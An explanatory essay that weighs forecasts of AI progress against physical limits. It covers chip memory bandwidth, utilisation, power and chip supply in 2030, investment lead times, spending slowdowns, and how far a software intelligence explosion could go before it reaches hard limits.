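A hypothetical chip that does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and reads 4 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory could do 500 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a language model multiplies each of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) by an input and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per weight. If each weight takes up one byte, the chip does 2 operations in the time it could have done 500, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

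The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight many times per reading. With 25 users the hypothetical chip reaches 10% of its capacity, and with 250 it could in principle reach 100%. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, explains this trade-off in the lecture *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. But the chip must read the stored data for each user's conversation separately, so long conversations make memory bandwidth the limit again. Pope thinks high-bandwidth memory helps little because it is "not getting hugely better."

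Dettmers is right about this engineering, but it limits how fast a given model runs on a given chip, and developers can change the model. He answers that the Transformer is already close to physically optimal. It needs only two kinds of step, one that processes information locally and one, called attention, that gathers information from further away. However, he doesn't calculate the optimum or say how far today's models are from it.

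People who build these systems still report large gains from fitting models to hardware. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that designing the model, the kernels and the chip together combines separate 2× gains into 100×. That figure is a round number from a podcast, and reaching it would take between six and seven doublings. But Patel also gives the concrete example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips. If the architecture were near its physical optimum, there should be much less left to gain.

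### Exponential resources for linear progress

The third premise is the least controversial. Dettmers takes his main example from physics, where experiments have become enormously expensive and have mostly ruled theories out. He adds that new ideas in a crowded field tend to refine old ones, so each contributes less. The formula that Ho and colleagues used for AI also has diminishing returns, because each equal step in capability multiplies the training compute by the same factor. Forecasters who trust the trend accept this but, unlike Dettmers, expect the supply of compute to keep growing exponentially.

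In his account, better GPUs used to provide the exponential growth, so developers got steady progress for roughly steady spending. Now that GPUs have stalled, spending has to grow exponentially instead. The record doesn't fit this story, because better chips account for only about 1.6× of the 5× annual growth in training compute, and much of the rest came from buying more chips. If chips had not improved at all and everything else had stayed the same, compute would have grown by

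5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 3.1× a year

and a thousandfold increase would have taken about six years instead of a little over four. Hennessy makes a similar comparison, with demand for compute growing 4× a year, about double the growth rate of GPUs.

A stall in chip improvement would therefore slow progress without stopping it, but the same figures make the cost more worrying. Developers have kept up the trend for years by spending more. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) found that training compute, growing 4× a year, was outpacing mobile phone adoption (2×) and genome sequencing (3.3×) at their peaks. Spending can't multiply like that for long, and if chips stopped improving, the money would run out sooner. How much sooner depends on how many chips, watts and dollars are available. Dettmers estimates none of these, so he gives readers no calculation to check for his "one or two years".

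### One-off gains in chips

Dettmers attributes the improvement in GPUs since 2018 to features that include 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers), high-bandwidth memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks the list is nearly complete, and the number formats illustrate why. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less bandwidth, so Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, and twice as many again at 4. But a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Halving the length again would leave four. Dettmers says that his own research identified the best formats, that chipmakers have adopted them, and that any further change will improve either speed or memory use while worsening the other.

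The dates are doubtful, because Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, already had 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory, which are half of the features that supposedly followed the peak. Buyers also benefit just as much from a faster number format as from a smaller transistor. A series of one-off gains can sustain exponential growth for as long as the series lasts, as Ge and colleagues proved for S-curves, so the important question is whether new gains will keep arriving.

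Dettmers thinks few hardware improvements are left. He allows for faster memory, better packaging and better racks, the cabinets of linked chips that each work almost as one large computer. Many current models consist of sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each token, and the experts must exchange data quickly. Pope says one rack limits the size of a layer of experts, which has pushed companies to link more chips together. Dettmers believes there is essentially one best way to arrange all this and that the gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

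Hennessy's slides support part of this pessimism. The time between generations of chipmaking technology is getting longer, and about ten years ago the industry abandoned the roadmap it had shared for 25 years because it had become too hard. Patel sees more room in specialised chips. In *Dylan Patel: NVIDIA's New Moat* (2026), he says that if Nvidia made only its mainline chip, competitors would beat it on cost and performance, and that Nvidia's deal for the chip company Groq will help it make other chips.

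Dettmers counts 4-bit arithmetic as a gain already made, because chips that can do it are on sale. Fu replies that the gain is still to come, because developers had hardly used this number format for training. Fu's way of counting is better for forecasting what AI models will do next, but Dettmers has the stronger point for forecasting the chips of 2030.

### How much room the idle hardware leaves

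Fu's main evidence is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into the model:

utilisation = operations the model needs ÷ (peak operations per second × running time)

He puts utilisation at about 20% for recent training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and often in single digits for inference (running a finished model). The 100,000 chips could in theory finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. They would need a little under five months at 40% utilisation and nine and a half months at 20%.

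The headroom is large, but it looks smaller beside a trend of 5× a year.

| Change | Gain in useful compute | Time the trend takes to deliver the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 20% to 40% | 2× | 5 months |
| The same, and 4-bit training doubles speed | 4× | 10 months |
| Utilisation rises from 20% to 100% | 5× | 12 months |
| The same, and 4-bit training doubles speed | 10× | 17 months |

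Chips always spend some time exchanging data, so no real run would achieve the 100% utilisation in the last two rows. Developers can also make these gains only once. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a team that has raised it from 20% to 40% can double it only once more, and then only in theory. A company can buy more chips every year, but better utilisation raises the level of compute without changing its later growth rate. If hardware limits were to stop compute growth in one or two years, a fourfold gain in utilisation would extend that growth by ten months.

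Inference has more room for improvement. At 5% utilisation, a perfect system would do 20 times as much work with the same chips. But as the hypothetical chip above shows, much of that capacity is idle because the chips are waiting for data from memory. Low utilisation therefore supports both Fu's claim that the chips could do far more arithmetic and Dettmers's claim that peak arithmetic speed has outpaced the memory that supplies the data. Better software can recover some of the lost capacity by grouping users' requests more efficiently. Shorter number formats help more directly, because a 4-bit weight needs half the bandwidth of an 8-bit one.

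Fu also thinks AI can help achieve the gains, since current models already help engineers write fast GPU kernels. *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026) summarises a January 2026 debate with Dettmers in which Fu called kernels the "final boss" of programming and said that AI agents were now good enough to work on them.

### The brain as a yardstick

Dettmers had made a similar argument ten years earlier. *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* (2015) compared the brain with artificial neural networks, estimated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ operations a second, and concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. By 2021 he had gone further, writing in a forum comment that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers."

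Steven Byrnes argued in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* (2021) that Dettmers's estimate was much too high. Dettmers had multiplied the number of neurons by the number of time steps per second, the synapses (connections) on each neuron, and the branches of the fibres that carry its incoming signals. He then multiplied by 25 to account for recent history (five past time steps for the synapse times five for the branch). This counts a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. Byrnes argued that a simulation could process each synapse, then each branch, and pass along only a summary, so the numbers of synapses and branches should be added rather than multiplied. It could also keep a running record of each neuron's state, which removes most of the factor of 25, and skip synapses that have not fired recently.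 These changes made the total about 50,000 times smaller.

Byrnes asked readers not to treat the smaller number as his own estimate of the brain's power, since he was only arguing that 10²¹ had no good basis. In December 2025 he added a note saying he was more confident than ever in this part of his reply.

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out a more basic flaw, which is that the compute needed to simulate a brain is an upper bound on what human-level AI needs, because a different design might do the same work with less. To show that AGI is impossible, Dettmers needs a lower bound, which studying neurons cannot provide. The brain also evolved to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, and neither limit applies to a data centre.

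Dettmers expected that computers would not match the brain before the end of the century, but on paper one cluster reached even his original figure in 11 years. OpenAI trained its 2026 model Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Nvidia rates each chip at roughly 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second, so the cluster's peak is about 10²¹. No training run achieves the peak, and four-bit operations are less precise than the ones Dettmers probably had in mind.

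### Ten probabilities multiplied

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a more explicit argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less. They listed ten things that must all happen by 2043 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

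| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
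| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The two hardware steps, running costs and the expansion of chips and power, have a joint probability of 0.16 × 0.46, or about 7%. If both were certain, the product would still be only 5.4%. The argument therefore depends less on hardware than Dettmers's essay does, and its conclusion is also weaker, because it allows for AGI after the date in question.

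The usual objection to such arguments is that they commit what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has called the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event looks improbable when divided into enough steps, because people rarely raise the later probabilities as much as the earlier steps warrant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did say that their probabilities were conditional. But their step on chips and power assumes a world that already has AI able to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, with cheap robots to match. Investors in that world would pay almost anything for more chips, so 46% looks low for this step. If each of the first five steps had a probability of 80%, and the other five stayed the same, the combined probability would be 12%.

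The 16% for running costs also looks low. *The Price of Progress* found that the efficiency of running models was tripling each year. At that rate, a system that cost $25,000 an hour would cost $25 after a little over six years. The trend may not last that long, but the two men were allowing 20 years. Their method has an advantage over Dettmers's essay, because readers who disagree can see which number to change.

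### The forecast after one year

Dettmers was clearly wrong to suggest that models might stop improving meaningfully after Google's Gemini. METR's longest measured time horizon more than doubled in the roughly two months after his essay, and growth on checkable tasks was still exponential in November 2026.

He had some reason to call the scaling results of 2025 unimpressive. In February of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a huge model that had been very difficult to train. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recounts that OpenAI deprecated the model after two months and shut it down in July. But even if GPT-4.5 was too expensive for its benefits, further scaling could still be worthwhile.

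Fu's claim that models lag behind the hardware has held up better. He had pointed to clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs whose effects were not yet fully visible in existing models, and Astra was trained on one of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that Astra had achieved AGI. Huang has a great deal to gain from the claim. The Next Web (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and has yet to book sales of the 400,000 GPUs Huang says are coming next. Dettmers could also reject the AGI label because Astra does no physical work. Whether or not Astra is AGI, a much larger cluster did produce a better model, although better methods may account for part of the improvement.

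Dettmers's forecast about scaling itself comes due between December 2026 and December 2027. The early end of that range already looks wrong. SemiAnalysis (2026) counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, though it considers 2028 less secure. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis, puts Anthropic at about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 10 a year later. Companies could still build all this and get disappointing models from it, which would partly vindicate Dettmers, but that result would not be visible before late 2027. His forecast that rack-level gains will run out comes due over the same December-to-December period.

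Dettmers's claim that GPUs have stopped improving could already be tested when he made it, but the usual figures don't settle it because they measure performance per chip, and he was writing about performance per cost. The best test would compare the performance per dollar of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with that of Rubin, the next generation, using the same number format. If Rubin is much cheaper per operation on those terms, he was wrong, and if nearly all of the gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic, he was right. His claim that AGI will never happen has no date, so it can be refuted but never confirmed.

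Some of the best evidence against a hardware limit on AI comes from Dettmers himself. He warned in the essay that expensive data centres could become a liability, because small Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai were reaching frontier performance with few resources. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (January 2026), he describes raising a small model's score on a test of real software bugs from 0% to 24%, close to the 25% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time. He did it mainly by correcting the model's mistakes in copying function names and calling tools. His team then trained a coding agent, at first with only 32 GPUs, that matched the larger model it learned from and could exceed it on a private codebase, given enough data from that codebase. The method still depends on big clusters, because someone else had to train the larger model first. But it does show that AI could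 become more capable even if hardware reached a limit.

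## The case that physical inputs set the pace

Dettmers dated the end of scaling without counting chips, watts or dollars. Several forecasters have counted them and reached a milder conclusion. They accept that the world could build enough hardware for transformative AI, but building it will take factories, power stations and a great deal of money. Outsiders can measure how fast these grow, so the forecasters argue that estimates of when transformative AI will arrive should start from those growth rates.

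Suppose transformative AI needs a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the size of Grok 4's in mid-2025. That run becomes possible in 2030 if training compute keeps growing 5× a year, but not until 2036 if growth slows to 2× a year. Nobody knows the real requirement, and better algorithms would bring both dates forward, but the six-year gap comes entirely from the supply of inputs.

### The largest training run possible in 2030

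In its 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which exceeds GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The researchers took four things that might get in the way (power, chips, data and latency), estimated how much of each a single developer could obtain in 2030, and worked out the largest run it would allow. For chips the conversion is

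training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × length of run

and for power they first divided the available watts by the watts each chip needs.

The power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts including cooling and networking, for a total of 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but the researchers expected hardware to become 4× more efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so it rises only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

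US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. If that grew 15% a year, it would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to other uses and 30 left for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts, slightly more than it needed. This assumes that developers can spread a run over several distant sites, because a single campus would probably have no more than 5 gigawatts.

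For chips, the study assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, the rate at which packaging and memory suppliers had recently been expanding. The data estimate used two rules of thumb: a training run takes about 6 operations per parameter (another word for a weight) per token, and a model should see about 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give

training compute = 6 × (*D* ÷ 20) × *D* = 0.3 *D*²

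where *D* is the number of tokens. The web's 500 trillion tokens of unique text would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than the trend requires. Images, video and repeated use of the same text raise the limit, but nobody knows by how much.

Latency is the least familiar of the four. Training processes data in batches, and each batch takes some minimum time however many chips there are, because it must pass through the model's layers one after another, with chips exchanging results at every layer. Bigger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, making them bigger adds little to what the model learns.

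| Limit | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | set by chip and network speeds | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

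Considering all four limits, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power was the most likely binding constraint, followed by chips. It also thought power was the limit that spending could ease most readily. Developers could build gas or solar plants in under two years, and by 2030 the power supply would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips. Expanding the grid was slower because transmission lines took about ten years, new power stations waited an average of five years for a connection, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Epoch AI therefore assumed no more power than utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

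The study's ranges are wide (the one for linked sites covers a factor of 100), so it is better evidence that the trend could continue than that it will. It also left open whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for a cluster.

The *International AI Safety Report* reaches much the same conclusion. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4–16 gigawatts and think US construction can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. They consider the limits on chip production significant but unlikely to stop growth before 2030 if investment continues, though they call investment a major unknown. Several of their figures match Epoch AI's, including the 10–40% of the world's AI chips that one company might own, so the report is closer to an endorsement of Epoch's work than to a second estimate.

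They also give two projections for training compute in 2030. Their summary has it growing 125-fold without hitting hard limits, while the main text notes that growth of 5× a year would multiply it by about 3,000. Starting from Grok 4, the first projection gives a training run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the second 1.5 × 10³⁰. The smaller run fits easily within Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹, but the larger is more than seven times that figure. At 5× a year, developers would pass Epoch AI's figure in spring 2029. The physical evidence therefore supports a few more years of growth at the current rate, but it is much weaker support for growth at that rate through 2030.

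### Longer waits for larger projects

Knowing how much the world could build by 2030 doesn't help much in predicting when companies will decide to build it. In a September 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho expect investors to pay for roughly a tenfold increase in compute, see what it earns, and then decide about the next one. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

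Each tenfold step also takes longer than the one before, because it needs something that is slower to build.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
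| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho summarise the table as one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they thought longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

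The rule doesn't obviously imply a five-year delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, which at 2.2× a year takes 5.3 years, until late 2030. That increase is 1.8 factors of ten, so if the lead time simply grew by a year for each factor of ten, the cluster would arrive 1.8 years late, in 2032.

Edelman and Ho say that the delays accumulate but give no formula. One way to get their date is to assume that investors finish each stage before ordering the next. The table gives a $300 billion project a lead time of four to five years. By the one-year rule, a $150 billion project would then take 3.7 to 4.7 years and a $1 trillion project 4.5 to 5.5. Done one after the other, the two would take 8.2 to 10.2 years, and the cluster would arrive between late 2033 and late 2035.

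The argument therefore depends heavily on whether investors wait, and OpenAI's partners apparently don't. Epoch AI was already tracking further OpenAI sites in Michigan, New Mexico and Wisconsin when the company's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, had a quarter of its planned capacity. If stages overlap this much, a delay of about two years is more likely than one of five.

Edelman and Ho raise several objections to their own argument. Investors might be able to use better benchmarks to predict what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for everything at once, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. Their best example is Colossus, the data centre that xAI built in Memphis in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take one to two years. They concede that the effect may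 be smaller than they estimate (at one point they compare eight months per tenfold increase with four), but they are confident about its direction. They also limit the claim to a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years if developers moved chips from other work to training.

Events have since moved faster than the essay expected. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, put the growth of compute spending at 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic. Colossus also no longer looks like an outlier. xAI aimed to bring its successor, Colossus 2, to a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that large sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Meta's Hyperion, which Edelman and Ho expected in late 2029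 or 2030, is now scheduled for January 2028.

The record for computing power at a single site offers them some support. It doubled every seven months from August 2024 to mid-2026. Under the schedules Epoch AI had collected by then, it would rise from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months. This would be a mild slowdown of the kind the essay predicted, but companies could still announce sites that open sooner, and construction schedules often slip.

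### How long a training run can last

A developer who can't get more chips can use the same chips for longer, and lengthening runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute between 2018 and 2025. The reason this has to stop at around nine months is economic. To have a finished model on a given date, a developer can start early with today's chips and methods, or wait and start with better ones. If chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year, a run of *T* years that ends on that date delivers effective compute proportional to

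*T* × *g*^(−*T*)

which is largest when *T* = 1 / ln *g*. In its analysis of training times, Epoch AI assumed 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware price-performance (the computing power a dollar buys). Then *g* is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is exactly Epoch AI's published estimate.

The 90% interval is 6 to 14 months, and actual runs could reach the limit any time between August 2025 and September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the best length, which falls to 4.6 months at 10× a year, the central figure in Epoch AI's later review. The 2024 study assumed a run of more than 300 days when it calculated that a 5-gigawatt campus could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In 4.6 months, the same campus would do less than half as much computation.

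Once runs stop lengthening, developers can keep up the trend only with more chips, which takes more money.

### When spending stops multiplying

Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates when limits on spending will slow the growth of computing power. It compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000–500,000 newer ones due at Abilene in 2026. This implies that the computing power of the largest training system grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55× a year. Chips' computing power per dollar improved about 1.4× a year, and higher spending accounted for the rest.

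The cost of the largest system was growing about 2.35× a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to around $25 billion in 2026. At that rate it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought companies might just manage, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought they could not pay unless AI had by then become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops growing, only the 1.4× is left. The six years from 2022 to 2028 would multiply the computing power of training systems by

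3.55⁶ ≈ 2,000

and at 1.4× a year the next factor of 2,000 would take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

A commenter offered an alternative estimate based on chip supply. If world chip production grew 1.3× a year and chips improved 1.2× a year, compute would grow about 1.55× a year after the slowdown. Nesov got about the same rate by assuming that the biggest companies would slowly get richer, and moved the date to 2045. Another commenter thought the original estimate might be too optimistic because chipmakers fund research from sales, so the 1.4× could also shrink if sales stop growing.

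Spending has so far grown faster than Nesov assumed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That money pays for much more than one training system, but if spending tripled again, it would pass $140 billion in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and says even this doesn't buy enough compute to meet demand.

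Faster spending also uses up the available money sooner. In June 2026, five of these companies were on course for their capital spending to exceed their cash from operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that they have to borrow or find outside investors. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, growth of 4× a year would require total spending to more than double annually. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current annual world output. Nesov's $140 billion may have been too low for 2028, but the late 2020s still seem a reasonable date for the slowdown, unless AI has greatly enlarged the economy by then.

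Nesov made the forecast conditional on AI failing to pay for its own growth, which he didn't particularly expect but couldn't rule out.

### Revenue and brains in place of benchmarks

The longest timeline in this group comes from *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025). Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, a definition of AGI that excludes physical tasks. He preferred to extrapolate Nvidia's revenue. He complained that forecasters with short timelines extrapolate some vague measure of impressiveness, when nobody knows how impressive an AI must be to do every remote job.

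The target for extrapolating Nvidia's revenue is the total wages worldwide for jobs that people can do from home. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of output, and these jobs account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces a quarter of world output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

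Erdil doubted that it would. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year during the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's revenue also seemed to have grown linearly since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach the target. He chose a path between exponential and linear growth, with the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling. At the time, Nvidia needed about seven more doublings to reach the target. If the first took a year and each later one took 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, all seven would take 26 years.

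The 30% figure is a judgment, and it accounts for most of the difference between eight years and 20. If the growth rate fell by only 10% per doubling, the same seven doublings would take about 10 years, so Erdil's claim that any slowdown would give a multi-decade timeline is too strong.

His second argument is about computing power. He expects AI to need at least as much compute as the people it replaces, at least at first, because its advantage over people is smallest on the last tasks it learns. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, humanity has about 10²⁵ in total. If price-performance keeps improving, $10 trillion a year would buy ten times that in 20 years. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together provided only about 4 × 10²¹.

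As with Dettmers's comparison, a different design might need less computation than the brain. The date also depends heavily on how fast the stock of AI chips grows. At the end of 2025, the world's stock was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, or 2 × 10²² operations a second. If it kept tripling every year, then in 2031 it would match Erdil's figure for all human brains. He gets a much later date by assuming that growth slows, so the brain comparison isn't independent evidence for the slowdown.

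Erdil also pointed out that AI earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100 equivalent, close to world output per person, and that this had not risen since ChatGPT's release despite much better models. He saw no reason to expect a large increase until AI had automated the economy. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had annualised revenue of $9 billion and perhaps a million H100 equivalents, which is close to Erdil's ratio. By May 2026 its revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion. If its compute was growing at a steady 4× a year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, its revenue per chip had nearly tripled in five months. Anthropic is only one company, and a very successful one, but Erdil didn't expect this sort of change so early.

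Nvidia's AI sales have grown more slowly, settling at about 70% a year after the jump in 2023, according to the same source. Seven doublings at that rate take nine years, so the revenue trend still points to the mid-2030s even if it never slows. Erdil gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. He gave only about a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration of algorithmic progress without much new hardware, and admitted that his arguments against one were not very strong. A reader who thinks such an acceleration is likely has little reason to accept the rest of his timeline.

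### The trends inside the forecasts

Someone who trusts the capability curve can correctly object that all these forecasters extrapolate too. Epoch AI extended the growth of data centres and packaging lines, Edelman and Ho extended OpenAI's spending, Nesov extended price-performance, and Erdil extended Nvidia's revenue. Several of these trends are also shorter than METR's, which goes back to 2019, and Edelman and Ho calculated their 2.2× from two spending estimates made a year apart.

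Forecasts based on physical trends have been no better at avoiding surprises. The 2024 study's assumptions about chip production and chip speed imply that annual shipments of computing power would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Epoch AI puts the measured rate since 2024 at about 2.5×, which is within that range. But OpenAI's spending soon grew faster than the 2.2× rate. A supplier's past growth reflects what customers used to order, and suppliers expand faster when customers offer to pay more.

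Suppliers won't always expand in time. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that spending $2 trillion a year on data centres requires other companies to make $2 trillion worth of equipment. At ordinary profit margins, a factory for turbines or transformers is worth building only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. Its owner may reasonably refuse to expand for a boom that could end in five years, even when AI companies have the money. Extrapolating investment misses this constraint, while extrapolating supplier growth misses the effect of higher prices, so it is worth doing both. Nesov and his commenter did, and their two estimates agreed at 1.55× a year, although each had adjusted some of the numbers by judgment.

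Extrapolating inputs still has an advantage over extrapolating capability, because inputs are parts of known totals. OpenAI can't use more than all of the world's AI chips, and investors can't spend more than the world produces. Someone who extends a spending trend can see when it would take 8% of world output and ask whether that is believable. The METR chart can't be checked this way, because a time horizon of a month or a year isn't a share of anything. Many inputs also have long lead times, so they are visible in advance. A new chip factory that will be running in 2030 is already under construction or in planning.

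World output can be treated as a fixed total only while AI leaves the economy growing at its usual rate. Epoch AI allows that compute could keep growing 4× a year if AI sharply accelerated economic growth, and Nesov and Erdil make similar exceptions. The slowdowns they forecast therefore apply to a world that AI has not yet transformed. If AI can speed up the building of factories and power stations before the late 2020s, the input forecasts give much less reason to expect a slowdown at the time it was supposed to begin.

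## The case that the physical limits are too distant to prevent a takeoff

Some writers expect AI to transform the economy before the slowdowns that Nesov and Erdil forecast. They accept that software, chips and energy have limits, but they think these limits lie many orders of magnitude above human-level AI. If so, AI could pass human ability, take over its own development and improve enormously before reaching them.

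Such a takeoff could begin without new factories. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Software here includes training methods, training data and ways of using a finished model. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation could design the next without waiting for new data centres, provided the research doesn't need ever more compute.

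Most inventions that help their inventors don't lead to explosive progress. MacAskill gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier. It saved time for researchers, including Xerox's own, and so helped to improve copiers, but the effect faded almost at once. For software progress to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. MacAskill puts the chance of this at about 50%, based on past efficiency gains in several kinds of software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which models the process in detail, gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

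### Three feedback loops and the room left in each

Even a self-sustaining feedback loop eventually reaches physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, estimates how far away those limits are. It considers three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. It measures progress from all three in effective compute.

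| Feedback loop | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| Better chip technology | about 2 with conventional chips, about 6 near the physical limit |
| More chips | about 5 with energy collected on Earth, about 14 with the Sun's entire output |

A software intelligence explosion could therefore increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, more than twice the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Better chip technology would bring the total to 18, and more chips would bring it to 23, or 32 if AI could use all the Sun's energy. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect the shortest delays in the software feedback loop and the longest in chip production, which requires new factories. The software loop would therefore be the fastest, and it also has the most room to grow on Earth.

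The software estimate starts from the human brain, which does about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes that a future GPT-6 will take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If that model were about as capable as a person, it would have used 100,000 times as much computation as the brain, leaving room for better software to cut training computation by five orders of magnitude.

Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and the rules AI developers use to balance computation against data imply that a brain should get about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides. Evolution also had no foresight and was limited to algorithms that neurons can run. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

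The gap of five orders of magnitude is based on a hypothetical model. Grok 4's training run used only 500 times the figure for the brain. If AI could match people after a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the gap would be four orders of magnitude. The more training compute human-level AI needs, the more room there is for software to improve afterwards.

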